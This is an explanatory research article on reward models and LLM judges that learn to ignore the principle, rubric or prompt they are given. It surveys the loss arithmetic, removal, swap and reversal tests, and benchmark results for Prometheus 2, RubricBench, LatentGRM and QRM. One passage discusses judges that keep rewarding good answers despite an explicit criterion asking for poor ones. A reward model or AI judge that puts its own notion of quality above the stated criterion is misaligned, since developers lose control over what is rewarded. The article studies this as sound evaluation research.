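# Reward models that learn to ignore the principle they are given

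## Why a reward model can learn to ignore its principle

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and scores how good the response is. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several drafts or to train another language model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model under training writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely.

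A principle-conditioned reward model takes a third input, called the principle. This is a sentence or short list in ordinary language that states what to reward, such as "prefer the concise answer". *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a customer service chatbot that should be brief and a research assistant that should go into detail. With an ordinary reward model, a developer who moves from one to the other typically has to collect new preference data and retrain. With a principle-conditioned model, the developer should only have to change a sentence in the principle.

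Training does not guarantee that a reward model's score depends on the principle it is given. If most principles in the training data favour the response that looks better anyway, the model can predict most of the labels from the responses alone. It may then collapse, meaning that its preferences follow generic quality (how good a response looks when no principle is stated) and barely change when the principle does.

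### Pairwise preferences and the Bradley-Terry loss

The training data for a reward model usually consists of comparisons: a prompt x, two responses, and a label for the response that a rater preferred. To get from comparisons to scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the statistics of paired comparisons. It turns the difference between two scores into a probability, as Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, set out:

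P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

Here r(x, y) is the score of response y. Only the difference between the scores, the margin, matters. A margin of 0 means even odds, and a margin of 2.2 means about 90% for the first response. Training then lowers the average of the following loss over the dataset, with y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the rejected one:

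loss = −ln σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

This loss is measured in nats, which are like bits but use the natural logarithm instead of base 2. A model that always gives even odds has a loss of ln 2, or 0.693 nats, per comparison. A model with a margin of 2.2 has a loss of 0.105 nats when the label agrees with it and 2.3 nats when the label disagrees.

Preference labels record which response won but not why. Yu and colleagues argue that an ordinary reward model therefore has to infer the criteria behind the choice, so it can learn to reward length when the raters cared about accuracy. They also observe that different rankings of the same responses can be right under different criteria, which a single score r(x, y) cannot express.

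Putting a principle p into the input changes the formula by one argument. The score r(x, y) becomes r(x, y, p), and the loss becomes

loss = −ln σ( r(x, y⁺, p) − r(x, y⁻, p) )

*Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the same loss for personalised reward models, with information about a user in place of p. The problem arises because nothing else about training has to change. The loss depends only on whether the model gets the label right and how confidently, not on how it does so. The functions r(x, y, p) that a network can represent include those that give the same score for every p. *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) uses information-theoretic work that calls this property optional ignorance, meaning that a model that may use side information may also ignore it.

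### Constitutional AI keeps the principles out of the reward model

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic used written principles differently in the method they published as *Constitutional AI*. A separate language model, the feedback model, used the principles to label comparisons between responses. For each comparison, it was given a conversation, two responses and one of 16 principles, drawn at random, and was asked which response was less harmful. Its probabilities for the two options became the label. Bai and colleagues produced 182,831 comparisons this way, mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, and trained a reward model on the mixture just as in RLHF.

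That reward model never saw a principle, so it could neither ignore one nor follow a new one. Bai and colleagues blended the principles into a single standard and found that drawing from all 16 gave "notably more robust" behaviour than using one principle for every label. In *SALMON*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) explicitly contrasted their method with this one and moved the principles, some of them negated, into the reward model's input.

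Suppose someone had trained a reward model on the Constitutional AI comparisons, with each comparison's principle added next to the prompt. All 16 principles were differently worded instructions to choose the less harmful response, so most pairs would presumably have had the same winner under any of them. Using the principle would therefore have done very little to help the reward model predict the winner.

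### What ignoring the principle costs

A reward model can predict most training labels correctly without using the principle. Suppose the prompt is "How does a vaccine work?" and there are two answers. Answer A is correct, clear and well organised, and it includes an example. Answer B is half as long, muddled and slightly wrong. The two answers are compared under ten principles. Nine are requirements such as accuracy, clarity, a sensible order or the use of an example, and A wins under each. The tenth is to use as few words as possible, so B wins. The dataset therefore has nine comparisons labelled A and one labelled B, all with the same prompt and answers, and a model that always chooses A is right on nine of the ten.

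Let a be the agreement rate, the share of training examples in which the principle favours the response that generic quality also favours. Here a = 0.9. Assume for now that the labels contain no errors and that every pair has one clearly better response. A model that is blind to the principle has to use one margin m, in favour of the better response, for all ten comparisons. Its average loss is

L(m) = −a ln σ(m) − (1 − a) ln σ(−m)

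The slope of this curve is σ(m) − a, so the loss is lowest where σ(m) = a, which means a margin of

m = ln( a / (1 − a) )

For a = 0.9 that is ln 9, about 2.20. The best blind model gives answer A a 90% chance under every principle, including the one that asks for brevity, and it is right nine times out of ten. Putting this margin back into the loss gives the binary entropy of a:

H(a) = −a ln a − (1 − a) ln(1 − a)

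A model that reads the principle can get its loss arbitrarily close to zero, because the principle determines the labels without error. Reading the principle can therefore reduce the loss by at most H(a).

| Agreement rate a | Accuracy of the best blind model | Its margin | Loss that reading the principle can save |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 0.693 nats |
| 0.9 | 90% | 2.20 | 0.325 nats |
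| 0.95 | 95% | 2.94 | 0.199 nats |

At an agreement rate of 0.95, a model can remove 71% of the coin-flip loss without using the text of any principle. It will also score 95% on a held-out test set with the same mix of principles, so a developer who looks only at that score will think the model works.

Reading the principle still lowers the loss unless a is exactly 1. With unlimited data, a large enough network and perfect optimisation, the model with the lowest loss is therefore one that reads the principle. The arithmetic shows how little collapse can raise the loss, but it doesn't predict that collapse will happen. Whether a real training run achieves the last 0.2 nats of improvement depends on everything else about the run.

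The general form drops the assumptions. Write L for the label, P for the principle, X for the prompt and Y₁, Y₂ for the responses. What the principle can contribute is the conditional mutual information

I(L; P | X, Y₁, Y₂) = H(L | X, Y₁, Y₂) − H(L | X, Y₁, Y₂, P)

that is, the uncertainty about the label once the prompt and responses are known, minus the uncertainty that remains when the principle is known as well. In the example the first term is H(a) and the second is zero.

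Real networks are not ideal predictors, so *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) measures how much of the information in an input a given family of models can use. For a family of limited size, this usable information is less than the mutual information. To measure it for one part of the input, Zhang and colleagues train one model with that part and one without it, then compare their log losses on held-out data. A part passes their "necessity" test if it adds more than 0.01 bits to what the rest of the input supplies. Otherwise, it counts as redundant.

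They ran such tests on preference data for features like response length, not for principles, but their numbers give a sense of scale. On a dataset of Reddit comments ranked by upvotes, the small model T5-base could extract 0.117 bits about the label from the entire text. In the vaccine example, generic quality alone supplies 0.53 bits out of a possible 1. A stronger model would extract more from the Reddit data, but ordinary preference labels are clearly much noisier than the noise-free ones in the example.

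The idealisation also ignores variation in agreement between pairs, which helps the blind model wherever it can tell which pairs have higher agreement. If half the pairs have an agreement rate of 1 and the other half 0.8, the average is still 0.9, but the saving in loss from reading the principle drops from 0.325 to 0.250 nats. The responses may also reveal the principle. If someone wrote the winning response to satisfy a demand for bullet points, a model can learn to reward the bullet points without reading the principle. Pairs with no clear winner on quality have the opposite effect, since a blind model can only guess at them and reading the principle reduces the loss most there.

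### Noise and a head start for generic quality

Label errors make collapse more likely because a blind model cannot distinguish them from rare disagreement. If every principle favours the better response but one label in ten is wrong, the best blind model has a margin of 2.20, an accuracy of 90% and a loss of 0.325 nats. These figures are the same as for the noise-free dataset with a = 0.9. The exceptions follow a rule stated by the principle in the noise-free dataset, but no rule in the noisy one. A model can distinguish the two datasets only by relating the exceptions to the text of the principles, which it has not yet learnt to do.

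Label noise also reduces how much a reward model gains from reading the principle. If one label in ten is flipped at random in a dataset with an agreement rate of 0.9, the best model that ignores the principle is right 82% of the time and has a loss of 0.471 nats. The best model that reads the principle has a loss of 0.325 nats instead of zero, because it can't predict which labels were flipped. Reading the principle therefore lowers the loss by 0.146 nats, compared with 0.325 without noise. At an agreement rate of 0.95, the same noise shrinks this difference from 0.199 to 0.080 nats.

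Human labels can be worse than that. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) cite only about 65% agreement between annotators on binary preference questions in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*. If the disagreement came only from independent errors, each annotator would be wrong about 23% of the time, and the saving at a = 0.9 would fall to roughly 0.06 nats. This estimate is too pessimistic for principle-conditioned data, because Pitis and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to unstated context, and a stated principle should remove some of it.

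The starting point of training also matters. Developers often start from a reward model already trained on ordinary preferences because it is good at judging responses, but such a model is blind by construction. A toy model with two parameters shows the effect. Parameter b represents generic quality, and c represents reading the principle. The margin in favour of the better response is b + c when the principle favours that response and b − c when it does not. If both parameters start at zero, the slope of the loss pushes c upwards with a strength of 0.5, whatever the agreement rate. If b starts at its best blind value instead, the push on c is 2a(1 − a), where a is the agreement rate. The push is then 0.18 at an agreement rate of 0.9, a reduction of about two thirds, and 0.095 at 0.95, a reduction of about four fifths.

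The toy example makes reading the principle easier than it really is, because it gives the network "what this principle favours" as an input. A real network has to work that out from two texts and the sentence stating the principle, while the generic score is available from the first step.

This effect is called gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term for the case where every example in a class contains one feature but only a fraction contain a second. The common feature slowed the learning of the rare one. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) shows the effect in a network with 500 hidden units that sorts points on a plane. When the points were shifted slightly, just enough that horizontal position alone could sort them, the network ignored vertical position.

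The parallel with principles is imperfect because in both studies the dominant feature fully explained the training examples, so the network could fit them without the other feature. A reward model that ignores its principle keeps getting the disagreeing examples wrong, and those errors continue to update its weights. Starvation should therefore slow the learning of principles more than prevent it, though a short fine-tuning run may end before the difference shows.

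Some developers choose their starting model with this in mind. Hong and colleagues, whose reward model takes its criterion from example comparisons in the input, started from plain pre-trained language models "to prevent biased prior preference distributions from post-training". This was a design choice rather than an experiment, so it does not show how much the precaution helps. Pitis and colleagues instead fine-tuned an existing unconditional reward model and still got it to follow principles, using data in which the preference between the same two responses reverses when the principle changes.

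### Three tests, each with two uses

Researchers test for collapse by changing the principle and observing the effect. They can delete it (the removal test), replace it with another (the swap test), or replace it with one that favours the opposite response (the reversal test). Each test has one version for finished models and another for datasets.

| Test | At evaluation: does this model read the principle? | In training: does this dataset require reading it? |
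|---|---|---|
| Removal | Delete the principle from a trained model's input and measure the accuracy lost. | Train a second model without principles and compare it with the first on held-out data. |
| Swap | Put a different principle on the same responses and check whether the preference changes where it should. | Shuffle the principles among the training examples, keep the labels, and train a second model on the result. |
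| Reversal | Put an opposed principle on the same responses and check whether the preference flips. | Count how often the same two responses occur with opposed principles and opposite labels. On such reversed pairs a blind model is right half the time. |

Deleting part of the input at evaluation is the easiest test to run, but its results are the hardest to interpret. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) explains that a model that has always seen two pieces of text may behave oddly when one is missing, so a change in its output could come from the missing information or just from the unfamiliar format.

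They preferred to swap part of the input, mainly in natural language inference, where a model decides whether a premise sentence supports a hypothesis sentence, contradicts it or does neither. They replaced the premise with one from another example, which nearly always made "neither" the right answer, and counted how often the model's answer changed. Swapping principles produces no such default answer. At an agreement rate of 0.9, two principles drawn at random pick the same winner 82% of the time, so a model that keeps its preference after a swap is usually right. A swap test on principles therefore has to count only the cases in which the correct answer changes, as it always does in the reversal test.

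A low flip rate when the principle is reversed does not by itself show that a model ignores the principle, because the model may also respond weakly to changes in the answer. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) prompted a general language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to decide whether medical answers met a written rubric item. When they reversed the rubric item and kept the conversation and answer fixed, the verdict flipped in 16.8% of cases for answers from one model and 32.2% for answers from another. When they instead kept the rubric item and replaced an answer written to satisfy it with one written to violate it, the verdict flipped in only 37.7% of 493 pairs, so insensitivity to the rubric cannot be this judge's whole problem. The judge was also a small prompted model that had not been trained as a reward model.

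### Why a test of the data does not settle the question about the model

The two columns of the table measure different things, which people have confused before in natural language inference. Several groups found that a model trained on the hypotheses alone, with no premises, did far better than chance. Many readers concluded that models trained on the full data were ignoring the premise too.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested that conclusion in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. On the standard dataset SNLI, their partial-input model reached 70% accuracy and their full model 91%. They then picked examples that a partial-input or bag-of-words model had got right and rewrote the context by hand so that the correct label changed, 600 examples in all across two datasets. The full model got 75% to 90% right for every type of label change except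 "neutral" to "entailment", where it got 42%. This suggests that the full model mostly used the context, even though the data allowed it to ignore it.

Elazar and colleagues tested more tasks and models and found both outcomes. On SQuAD2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, a model that saw only the questions scored up to 98.5%, yet the full models changed their answers in at least about 98% of swaps. On MNLI, another inference dataset, a model that saw only the hypothesis scored up to 62%, compared with 35% for always guessing the most common label, and the full models changed their answers in only 47% to 82% of swaps. On datasets where partial input raised the score by less than ten points, nearly all models passed the swap test. If the same holds for reward models, a model trained on a dataset that requires the principle probably uses it, but if the dataset doesn't require the principle,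 the model has to be tested to find out.

Adding swapped examples with corrected labels to the MNLI training data raised the rate at which one model, T5-large, changed its answer after a swap from 71.5% to 99.7%. Its ordinary accuracy stayed at 89.3%, so ordinary accuracy did not show whether the model used the premise.

A reward model can learn to use its extra input incorrectly even when the training data can't be predicted without it. Wang and colleagues studied personalised reward models, which receive a user's past comparisons instead of a principle. One model's training accuracy was 97.06% with those comparisons and 48.44%, no better than guessing, without them, so by the removal test it depended almost entirely on its context. But when Wang and colleagues reversed the labels in the context, so that it described a user with the opposite tastes, on average only 14.05% of the initially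 correct predictions changed.

They suggest that the models may rely on other cues in the context, such as which questions the user had asked before, instead of which answers the user preferred. The 97% is also accuracy on the training data, so some of it may be memorisation. This shortcut may be rarer with written principles, which are shorter and more explicit than a history of comparisons. Still, a removal test detects any use of the extra input, including the wrong kind, so testing whether the preference moves in the direction the input specifies requires swapping or reversing the input.

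## Prometheus 2 and Preference Bench: deleting or reversing the criterion

Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) built Prometheus 2, a generative reward model, because open-source judges mostly assessed general qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness. The model takes a principle, which its developers call a criterion, along with a prompt and one or two responses. It writes an assessment, then gives a score from 1 to 5 or picks the better response. The developers trained it on about 300,000 examples covering 1,000 criteria, so it had plenty of opportunity to learn to use them.

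Two months later, Pitis and colleagues deleted the criteria from Preference Bench, the test set that came with the model. Accuracy was 0.951 with the criteria and 0.950 without them. The tiny difference is mostly due to the test set, though it looks like complete collapse.

### Where the pairs came from

The data goes back to an earlier model, *Prometheus*, for which Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) wrote 50 scoring rubrics by hand and had GPT-4 expand them to 1,000. GPT-4 then wrote 20 instructions to suit each rubric and five responses to each instruction, one meant to earn each score from 1 to 5 under that rubric. This produced 100,000 scored responses.

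For Prometheus 2, Kim and colleagues paired the five responses to each instruction in all ten possible ways and labelled the one with the higher score as the winner, which gave another 200,000 examples. They trained one model on the scores and another on the comparisons, then merged the two models' weights.

The dataset was designed to avoid some shortcuts. It has equal numbers of each score and of "A" and "B" verdicts, and a response's length was not meant to reveal its score. But each instruction has only one criterion, so the data contains no reversed pairs. A response that GPT-4 wrote to deserve 1 out of 5 on one criterion is also likely to look worse in general. The instruction can also help a model guess the criterion, because GPT-4 wrote the instruction to suit it. For example, a rubric about whether a text is formal enough to send to one's boss would not come with a maths problem.

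In the first Prometheus paper, Kim and colleagues retrained the 7-billion-parameter model without rubrics and compared its scores with GPT-4's. On rubrics from the training set, the correlation fell only from 0.860 to 0.837. It fell from 0.847 to 0.745 on new rubrics, and from 0.457 to 0.355 on Vicuna Bench, a set of 80 chat prompts with handwritten rubrics. The rubric therefore mattered more on tests that differed more from the training data. The model without rubrics still received a reference answer that deserved a 5, from which it could partly infer what the rubric required. Removing the reference answer instead of the rubric reduced the correlation on the training rubrics to 0.642.

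Natural language inference had the same problem years earlier. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a model on the hypotheses alone for ten datasets. On six of them, the model was clearly more accurate than always guessing the most common label. The margin was widest on SNLI, whose writers had seen a premise and written one hypothesis for each label, so the hypothesis alone gave clues to its label. GPT-4 similarly saw a criterion and wrote one response for each score, so a response alone can give clues to its score.

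Poliak and colleagues recommended that new inference datasets come with such a partial-input baseline. Researchers still use the method. For example, *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) trains a hypothesis-only version of the language model ELECTRA.

### Deleting the criterion

Preference Bench was built the same way as the training data, with 200 prompts, 200 criteria and about 2,000 comparisons, of which Pitis and colleagues used 1,998. They also tested the models on their own reversed pairs, where a model that ignores the criterion should be right half the time. In a second version of these pairs, a short scenario implies what the user needs without stating the criterion.

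Besides Prometheus 2, they tested two ordinary reward models, UltraRM and Mistral RM, and several general language models prompted to act as judges. "Instruct" marks the Llama 3 models that Meta trained to follow instructions; the other Llama 3 models are base versions.

| Model | Preference Bench, no criterion | Preference Bench, with criterion | Reversed pairs, no criterion | Reversed pairs, with criterion | Reversed pairs, with scenario |
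|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2 (7B) | 0.950 | 0.951 | 0.503 | 0.799 | 0.675 |
| UltraRM (13B) | 0.888 | 0.910 | 0.523 | 0.876 | 0.773 |
| Mistral RM (7B) | 0.894 | 0.915 | 0.510 | 0.867 | 0.749 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.831 | 0.827 | 0.518 | 0.679 | 0.634 |
| Llama 3 Instruct (8B) | 0.883 | 0.898 | 0.494 | 0.850 | 0.745 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 0.800 | 0.811 | 0.496 | 0.726 | 0.669 |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 0.916 | 0.929 | 0.516 | 0.925 | 0.811 |
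| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.854 | 0.860 | 0.502 | 0.901 | 0.748 |

On Preference Bench, Prometheus 2 got about two more of the 1,998 comparisons right with the criterion than without it. No other model's accuracy rose by more than 0.022, and Llama 3 8B did slightly worse with the criterion. The reward models and the stronger judges were right about nine times in ten without it, so the agreement rate of Preference Bench is probably around 0.9, as in the vaccine example. Prometheus 2 is even more accurate, presumably because it has learnt from 300,000 similar examples what GPT-4's higher-scoring responses look like.

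A benchmark like this cannot detect collapse. A model that ignored every criterion could still score 0.95, higher than GPT-4 Turbo. A model that followed every criterion would also score well, and the two would differ on only a few pairs.

On the reversed pairs, Prometheus 2's accuracy rose from 0.503 to 0.799 when it received the criterion, so it does use criteria. It still got a fifth of these pairs wrong, although they were meant to be easy and Pitis and colleagues agreed with 97% of the labels in a blind check of 100 pairs. If the model follows the criterion correctly in a share r of cases, and otherwise chooses without using it and is right half the time, its accuracy is r + (1 − r)/2, and 0.799 corresponds to r = 0.60. The same calculation gives 0.80 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.85 for Llama 3 70B Instruct. A model may also misread some criteria, so r is only a rough measure of how often it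 uses them.

Mistral RM scored 0.867 on the reversed pairs, better than Prometheus 2, even though it was trained on ordinary preference datasets and Prometheus 2 was trained on 300,000 criterion-conditioned examples. Both models started from the same version of Mistral 7B. The test format may explain part of the difference. Prometheus 2 was trained with reference answers but tested without them, and it judged both responses together while the other models scored each response separately.

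Fine-tuning on 40,000 of the comparisons used for Prometheus 2 raised Mistral RM's accuracy on reversed pairs to 0.908, Pitis and colleagues found. This is direct evidence that the data alone did not cause Prometheus 2 to neglect the criterion. Training on pairs where the criterion agrees with quality can therefore improve the use of criteria somewhat, at least in a model that already uses them.

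A third dataset, Multifaceted Bench, uses system prompts as criteria, but its pairs were not designed to depend on them. Scores are lower on this dataset, where Prometheus 2 went from 0.573 to 0.644 and GPT-4 Turbo from 0.501 to 0.640.

### Asking for nonsense and for bad answers

Pitis and colleagues then attached two adversarial criteria to existing pairs. The "nonsense" criterion describes a game in which responses should make no sense and ratings should be random. The "negative" criterion is a request for examples of how an assistant should not respond, with the instruction "You should give poor responses higher ratings."

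The original labels remained the answer key. Under the nonsense criterion, random ratings would agree with the labels half the time, so the target is 0.50. A model that followed the negative criterion perfectly would reverse all its usual preferences, so if its usual accuracy is q, it should now score 1 − q. For Prometheus 2 on Preference Bench, that is 0.05.

The second set of pairs was a sample of 1,000 from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with two models and vote for the better response. Human votes are noisier, and without a criterion the models agreed with them between 61% and 78% of the time. Raw scores under the negative criterion are therefore hard to compare across datasets. If a model flips its usual preference in a share f of cases, whether or not that preference was right, its score n is

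n = q(1 − f) + (1 − q)f, so f = (q − n) / (2q − 1)

The last two columns below give this implied flip rate, where 100% would mean perfect obedience.

| Model | Nonsense, Preference Bench | Nonsense, Arena | Negative, Preference Bench | Negative, Arena | Flips, Preference Bench | Flips, Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2 (7B) | 0.876 | 0.685 | 0.711 | 0.618 | 27% | 21% |
| UltraRM (13B) | 0.597 | 0.718 | 0.467 | 0.719 | 54% | 10% |
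| Mistral RM (7B) | 0.808 | 0.667 | 0.505 | 0.648 | 49% | 23% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.800 | 0.624 | 0.776 | 0.575 | 8% | 24% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (8B) | 0.738 | 0.543 | 0.865 | 0.698 | 2% | 6% |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 0.678 | 0.289 | 0.801 | 0.589 | 0% | 8% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 0.289 | 0.452 | 0.308 | 0.352 | 73% | 77% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.493 | 0.498 | 0.309 | 0.393 | 77% | 74% |

Prometheus 2 still chose the better response in 71% of Preference Bench pairs when the reversed criterion favored the worse one. The two strongest judges flipped about three quarters of their preferences, and most of the others flipped far fewer.

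UltraRM, one of the odd cases, had an accuracy of 0.771 on Chatbot Arena without a criterion. Its accuracy fell to 0.718 under the nonsense criterion and 0.719 under the negative one. The drops were nearly equal even though the criteria differ in meaning, which looks like mild disturbance from extra text in the prompt. On Preference Bench, however, it flipped more than half its preferences under the negative criterion. The two responses there often differ widely in quality, which may have made the poor one easier to identify.

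Under the nonsense criterion, Llama 3 70B agreed with only 28.9% of the Arena votes, so it picked the losing response 71% of the time. Reversing those choices would match the human votes more often than its ordinary judgments did, which agreed with 60.6% of them. One possible reason is that the criterion makes two conflicting requests, to reward nonsense and to rate randomly. Rewarding nonsense should push the model's score below 0.50, while random ratings would put it at 0.50. But the model scored 0.678 on Preference Bench under the same criterion, so it did not consistently reward nonsense.

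The scoring method makes the nonsense results even harder to interpret. Accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher score. If the criterion reduced a reward model's margins from 3 to 0.01 without changing their direction, the model would treat the responses almost equally, but its accuracy would not change. GPT-4 Turbo had an advantage because it gave whole-number ratings and Pitis and colleagues broke ties at random, so it would score about 0.50 if it gave every response the same rating. Its near-perfect results of 0.493 and 0.498 may therefore be partly due to ties. The negative criterion is more informative than the nonsense one.

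### Is it sensible to ignore such criteria?

Few people would ask a reward model for random ratings. A model that keeps rewarding good answers when told to reward bad ones may seem to be behaving well, and a developer might even want this if outsiders could tamper with the criterion. The prompts were also ambiguous. The one for the Llama 3 models and GPT-4 Turbo instructed the judge to rate the response on the criterion, "ignoring other aspects of the answer (such as overall quality)". But its opening line called for scores based on both the criterion and the quality of the answers, and it also called for ratings that match a reasonable human's.

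Deliberate refusal does not explain the results well, however. Refusals would be expected mainly from the models with the most training in responding to requests, but GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B Instruct complied most often, and the base Llama 3 models, which had no such training, rarely did. The negative criterion also contains nothing harmful, and asking for poor answers has ordinary uses, such as collecting bad examples for teaching.

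The objection does hold for Llama 3 8B Instruct. That model got 85% of the reversed pairs right, so it clearly used ordinary criteria, yet it flipped only 2% of its preferences on Preference Bench under the negative criterion. Reversing a whole idea of quality seems to be a different skill from checking whether a text has a formal tone, so a low flip rate here is weak evidence that a model ignores criteria in normal use. The case against Prometheus 2 does not depend on the flip rate, because the model also got a fifth of the reversed pairs wrong, and those pairs used ordinary criteria.

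### Rubrics and judges in 2026

All these scores come from models of 2023 and 2024, which developers have long since replaced. More recent judges use criteria much better when the right choice between two responses depends on them.

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, March 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of responses. For each pair, human experts who saw only the instruction wrote a rubric of two to ten yes-or-no questions. The table shows the judges' accuracy in per cent with no rubric, with a rubric they wrote themselves, and with the human one.

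| Judge | No rubric | Self-written rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

The human rubric added between 25 and 46 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for Prometheus 2 on Preference Bench. Much of this difference comes from the choice of pairs. Zhang and colleagues chose pairs with complex instructions, flawed reasoning, or a worse response that looked better because it was at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident in tone. A judge that goes by general appearance will choose the wrong response in many of these pairs. They also selected some pairs based on errors that judge models had made, which probably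 lowered the scores without a rubric.

The judges without a rubric also gave their verdict directly, while those with one first checked the responses against it. That extra step might help regardless of what the rubric contains. The self-written rubrics control for this, because the judge follows the same steps with different criteria. Replacing them with human rubrics still added 22 to 28 points, so the content of the criteria made a large difference. The number of criteria also mattered, with Gemini 3 Flash rising from 75.4% with two randomly chosen human criteria to 85.3% with eight.

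Some of the remaining errors look like collapse on a small scale. One rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge wrote that response B failed this requirement, then chose B because it preferred B's diagnosis and explanation. The judge had clearly understood the criterion, but general quality still decided the verdict. In another case, both responses met every item on the rubric, and the judge broke the tie with a consideration of its own about healthy hydration.

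RubricBench has only one human rubric per pair, and it is meant to identify the response that people preferred, so it cannot show whether a judge's verdict would change if the criterion favoured the other response. *Judging in Latent Space* (Yuan, Liang and colleagues, October 2026) tested this more directly. Its judge, LatentGRM, reasons in a sequence of numerical vectors instead of words, which makes it about six to seven times faster than a comparable judge that writes out its reasoning.

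They took 398 pairs from the benchmark RewardBench and made two edited versions of each rubric to use alongside the original. In one, they changed a criterion so that it favoured a particular response. In the other, they reworded the same criterion without changing its meaning. For a question about who created Superman, the original criterion called for a concise answer without unnecessary elaboration. The changed version called for thorough detail beyond the minimum facts, and the reworded version called for a brief answer without extraneous information. Another language model, GLM-5.2, wrote the edits and checked them in a separate call, without seeing the benchmark's labels or the judge's verdicts.

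Yuan and colleagues measured the log-odds of the response that the changed criterion favoured, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the other response's. In the Bradley-Terry model, this is the margin. By the end of the judge's reasoning, the changed criterion had moved the log-odds by 4.58 on average, enough to raise a probability of 50% to 99%. Rewording the criterion had a much smaller effect at that point.

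The reworded criterion serves as a control, because any edit to a prompt can change a language model's output even if the meaning stays the same. Suppose a judge changes its verdict in 15% of pairs after a swap of criteria. If it also does so in 14% of pairs after a rewording, the swap is almost no evidence about whether the judge understands criteria. If rewording changes only 1% of verdicts, most of the swap's effect must come from something other than the new wording. The 2024 tests lacked this control, so UltraRM's five-point drop on Chatbot Arena is hard to interpret.

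The reworded control cannot rule out every shortcut. For example, a judge might associate the word "detail" with longer responses without using the rest of the criterion, and the control would not detect this. The result is also an average shift in log-odds, so it doesn't show how many verdicts changed. Even a large shift can leave a judge's verdict unchanged if its initial log-odds strongly favored the other response.

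Yuan and colleagues also restored the original rubric in the prompt but supplied the reasoning vectors that the judge had produced under the changed rubric. The preference still moved by 2.75, so the judge's reasoning carried information about the criterion.

LatentGRM's training data has much the same weakness as Prometheus 2's. Its 35,612 examples come from OpenRubrics, a dataset that keeps a generated rubric only if its verdict matches the existing preference label. The training rubrics therefore always supported the preferred response, yet LatentGRM responded strongly when a criterion changed. It started from Qwen3, a general language model that could probably already follow written criteria, and fine-tuning evidently did not erase that ability.

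## Reward models that ignore the user's prompt

An ordinary reward model isn't given a principle, but it can ignore the user's prompt in much the same way. Almost every pair of responses in a preference dataset appears with only one prompt, so a model can learn which response was preferred without learning what the user asked for. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of this in a strong reward model and introduces a way to measure and reduce it.

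### Swapping the prompt

The test used QRM-Llama3-8B, one of the best reward models of its size in 2024. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) reports that it scored 91.2 on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which the better response is known. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model on the same Llama 3 base scored 83.6.

Mao and colleagues took response pairs from two of the model's training datasets and computed the margin with the right prompt. They then recomputed it with other prompts from the same dataset and took the mean and standard deviation of those margins. The margins under the wrong prompts still centred on the original values. The paper presents this result in a plot and gives no average difference or flip rate, so readers can't tell how often the preference changed.

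QRM estimates 19 attributes of a response, such as helpfulness and correctness, and a small "gating" network that reads only the prompt sets the weight of each attribute. But if one response scores higher on nearly all the attributes, changing their weights will rarely make the other one win. This may partly explain why the margins were so stable.

A model can also use the prompt in its scores without using it to compare responses. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) points out that a model can add any amount to all the scores for a prompt without changing the margins between them. *Poolwise* (2026) reports that 53% of the variation in the scores of a newer model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, lies between prompts. It also reports a margin of 3.16 for random-prompt mismatch, so the model does react when a response doesn't belong to its prompt. But if swapping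 the prompt lowers two responses' scores by three points each, the margin between them stays the same.

The mismatch margin fell to 0.51 when the input lacked the chat template's end marker. A formatting mistake can therefore make a reward model look much less sensitive to the prompt than it is.

### Splitting the margin in two

Mao and colleagues split the score into a prompt-free part, which depends only on the response, and a prompt-related part, which depends on both:

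r(x, y) = r_free(y) + r_related(x, y)

For two fixed responses y₁ and y₂, let m(x) be the margin under prompt x. It splits in the same way:

m(x) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = f + d(x)

Mao and colleagues explain in a poster on the work that f here represents which response the model would favour, and how strongly, if the prompt were unknown, and d(x) is what the prompt adds. The prompt-free part can include real quality, but also a preference for longer responses or a familiar style. For example, *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models rank the outputs of their own base model higher than other reward models do.

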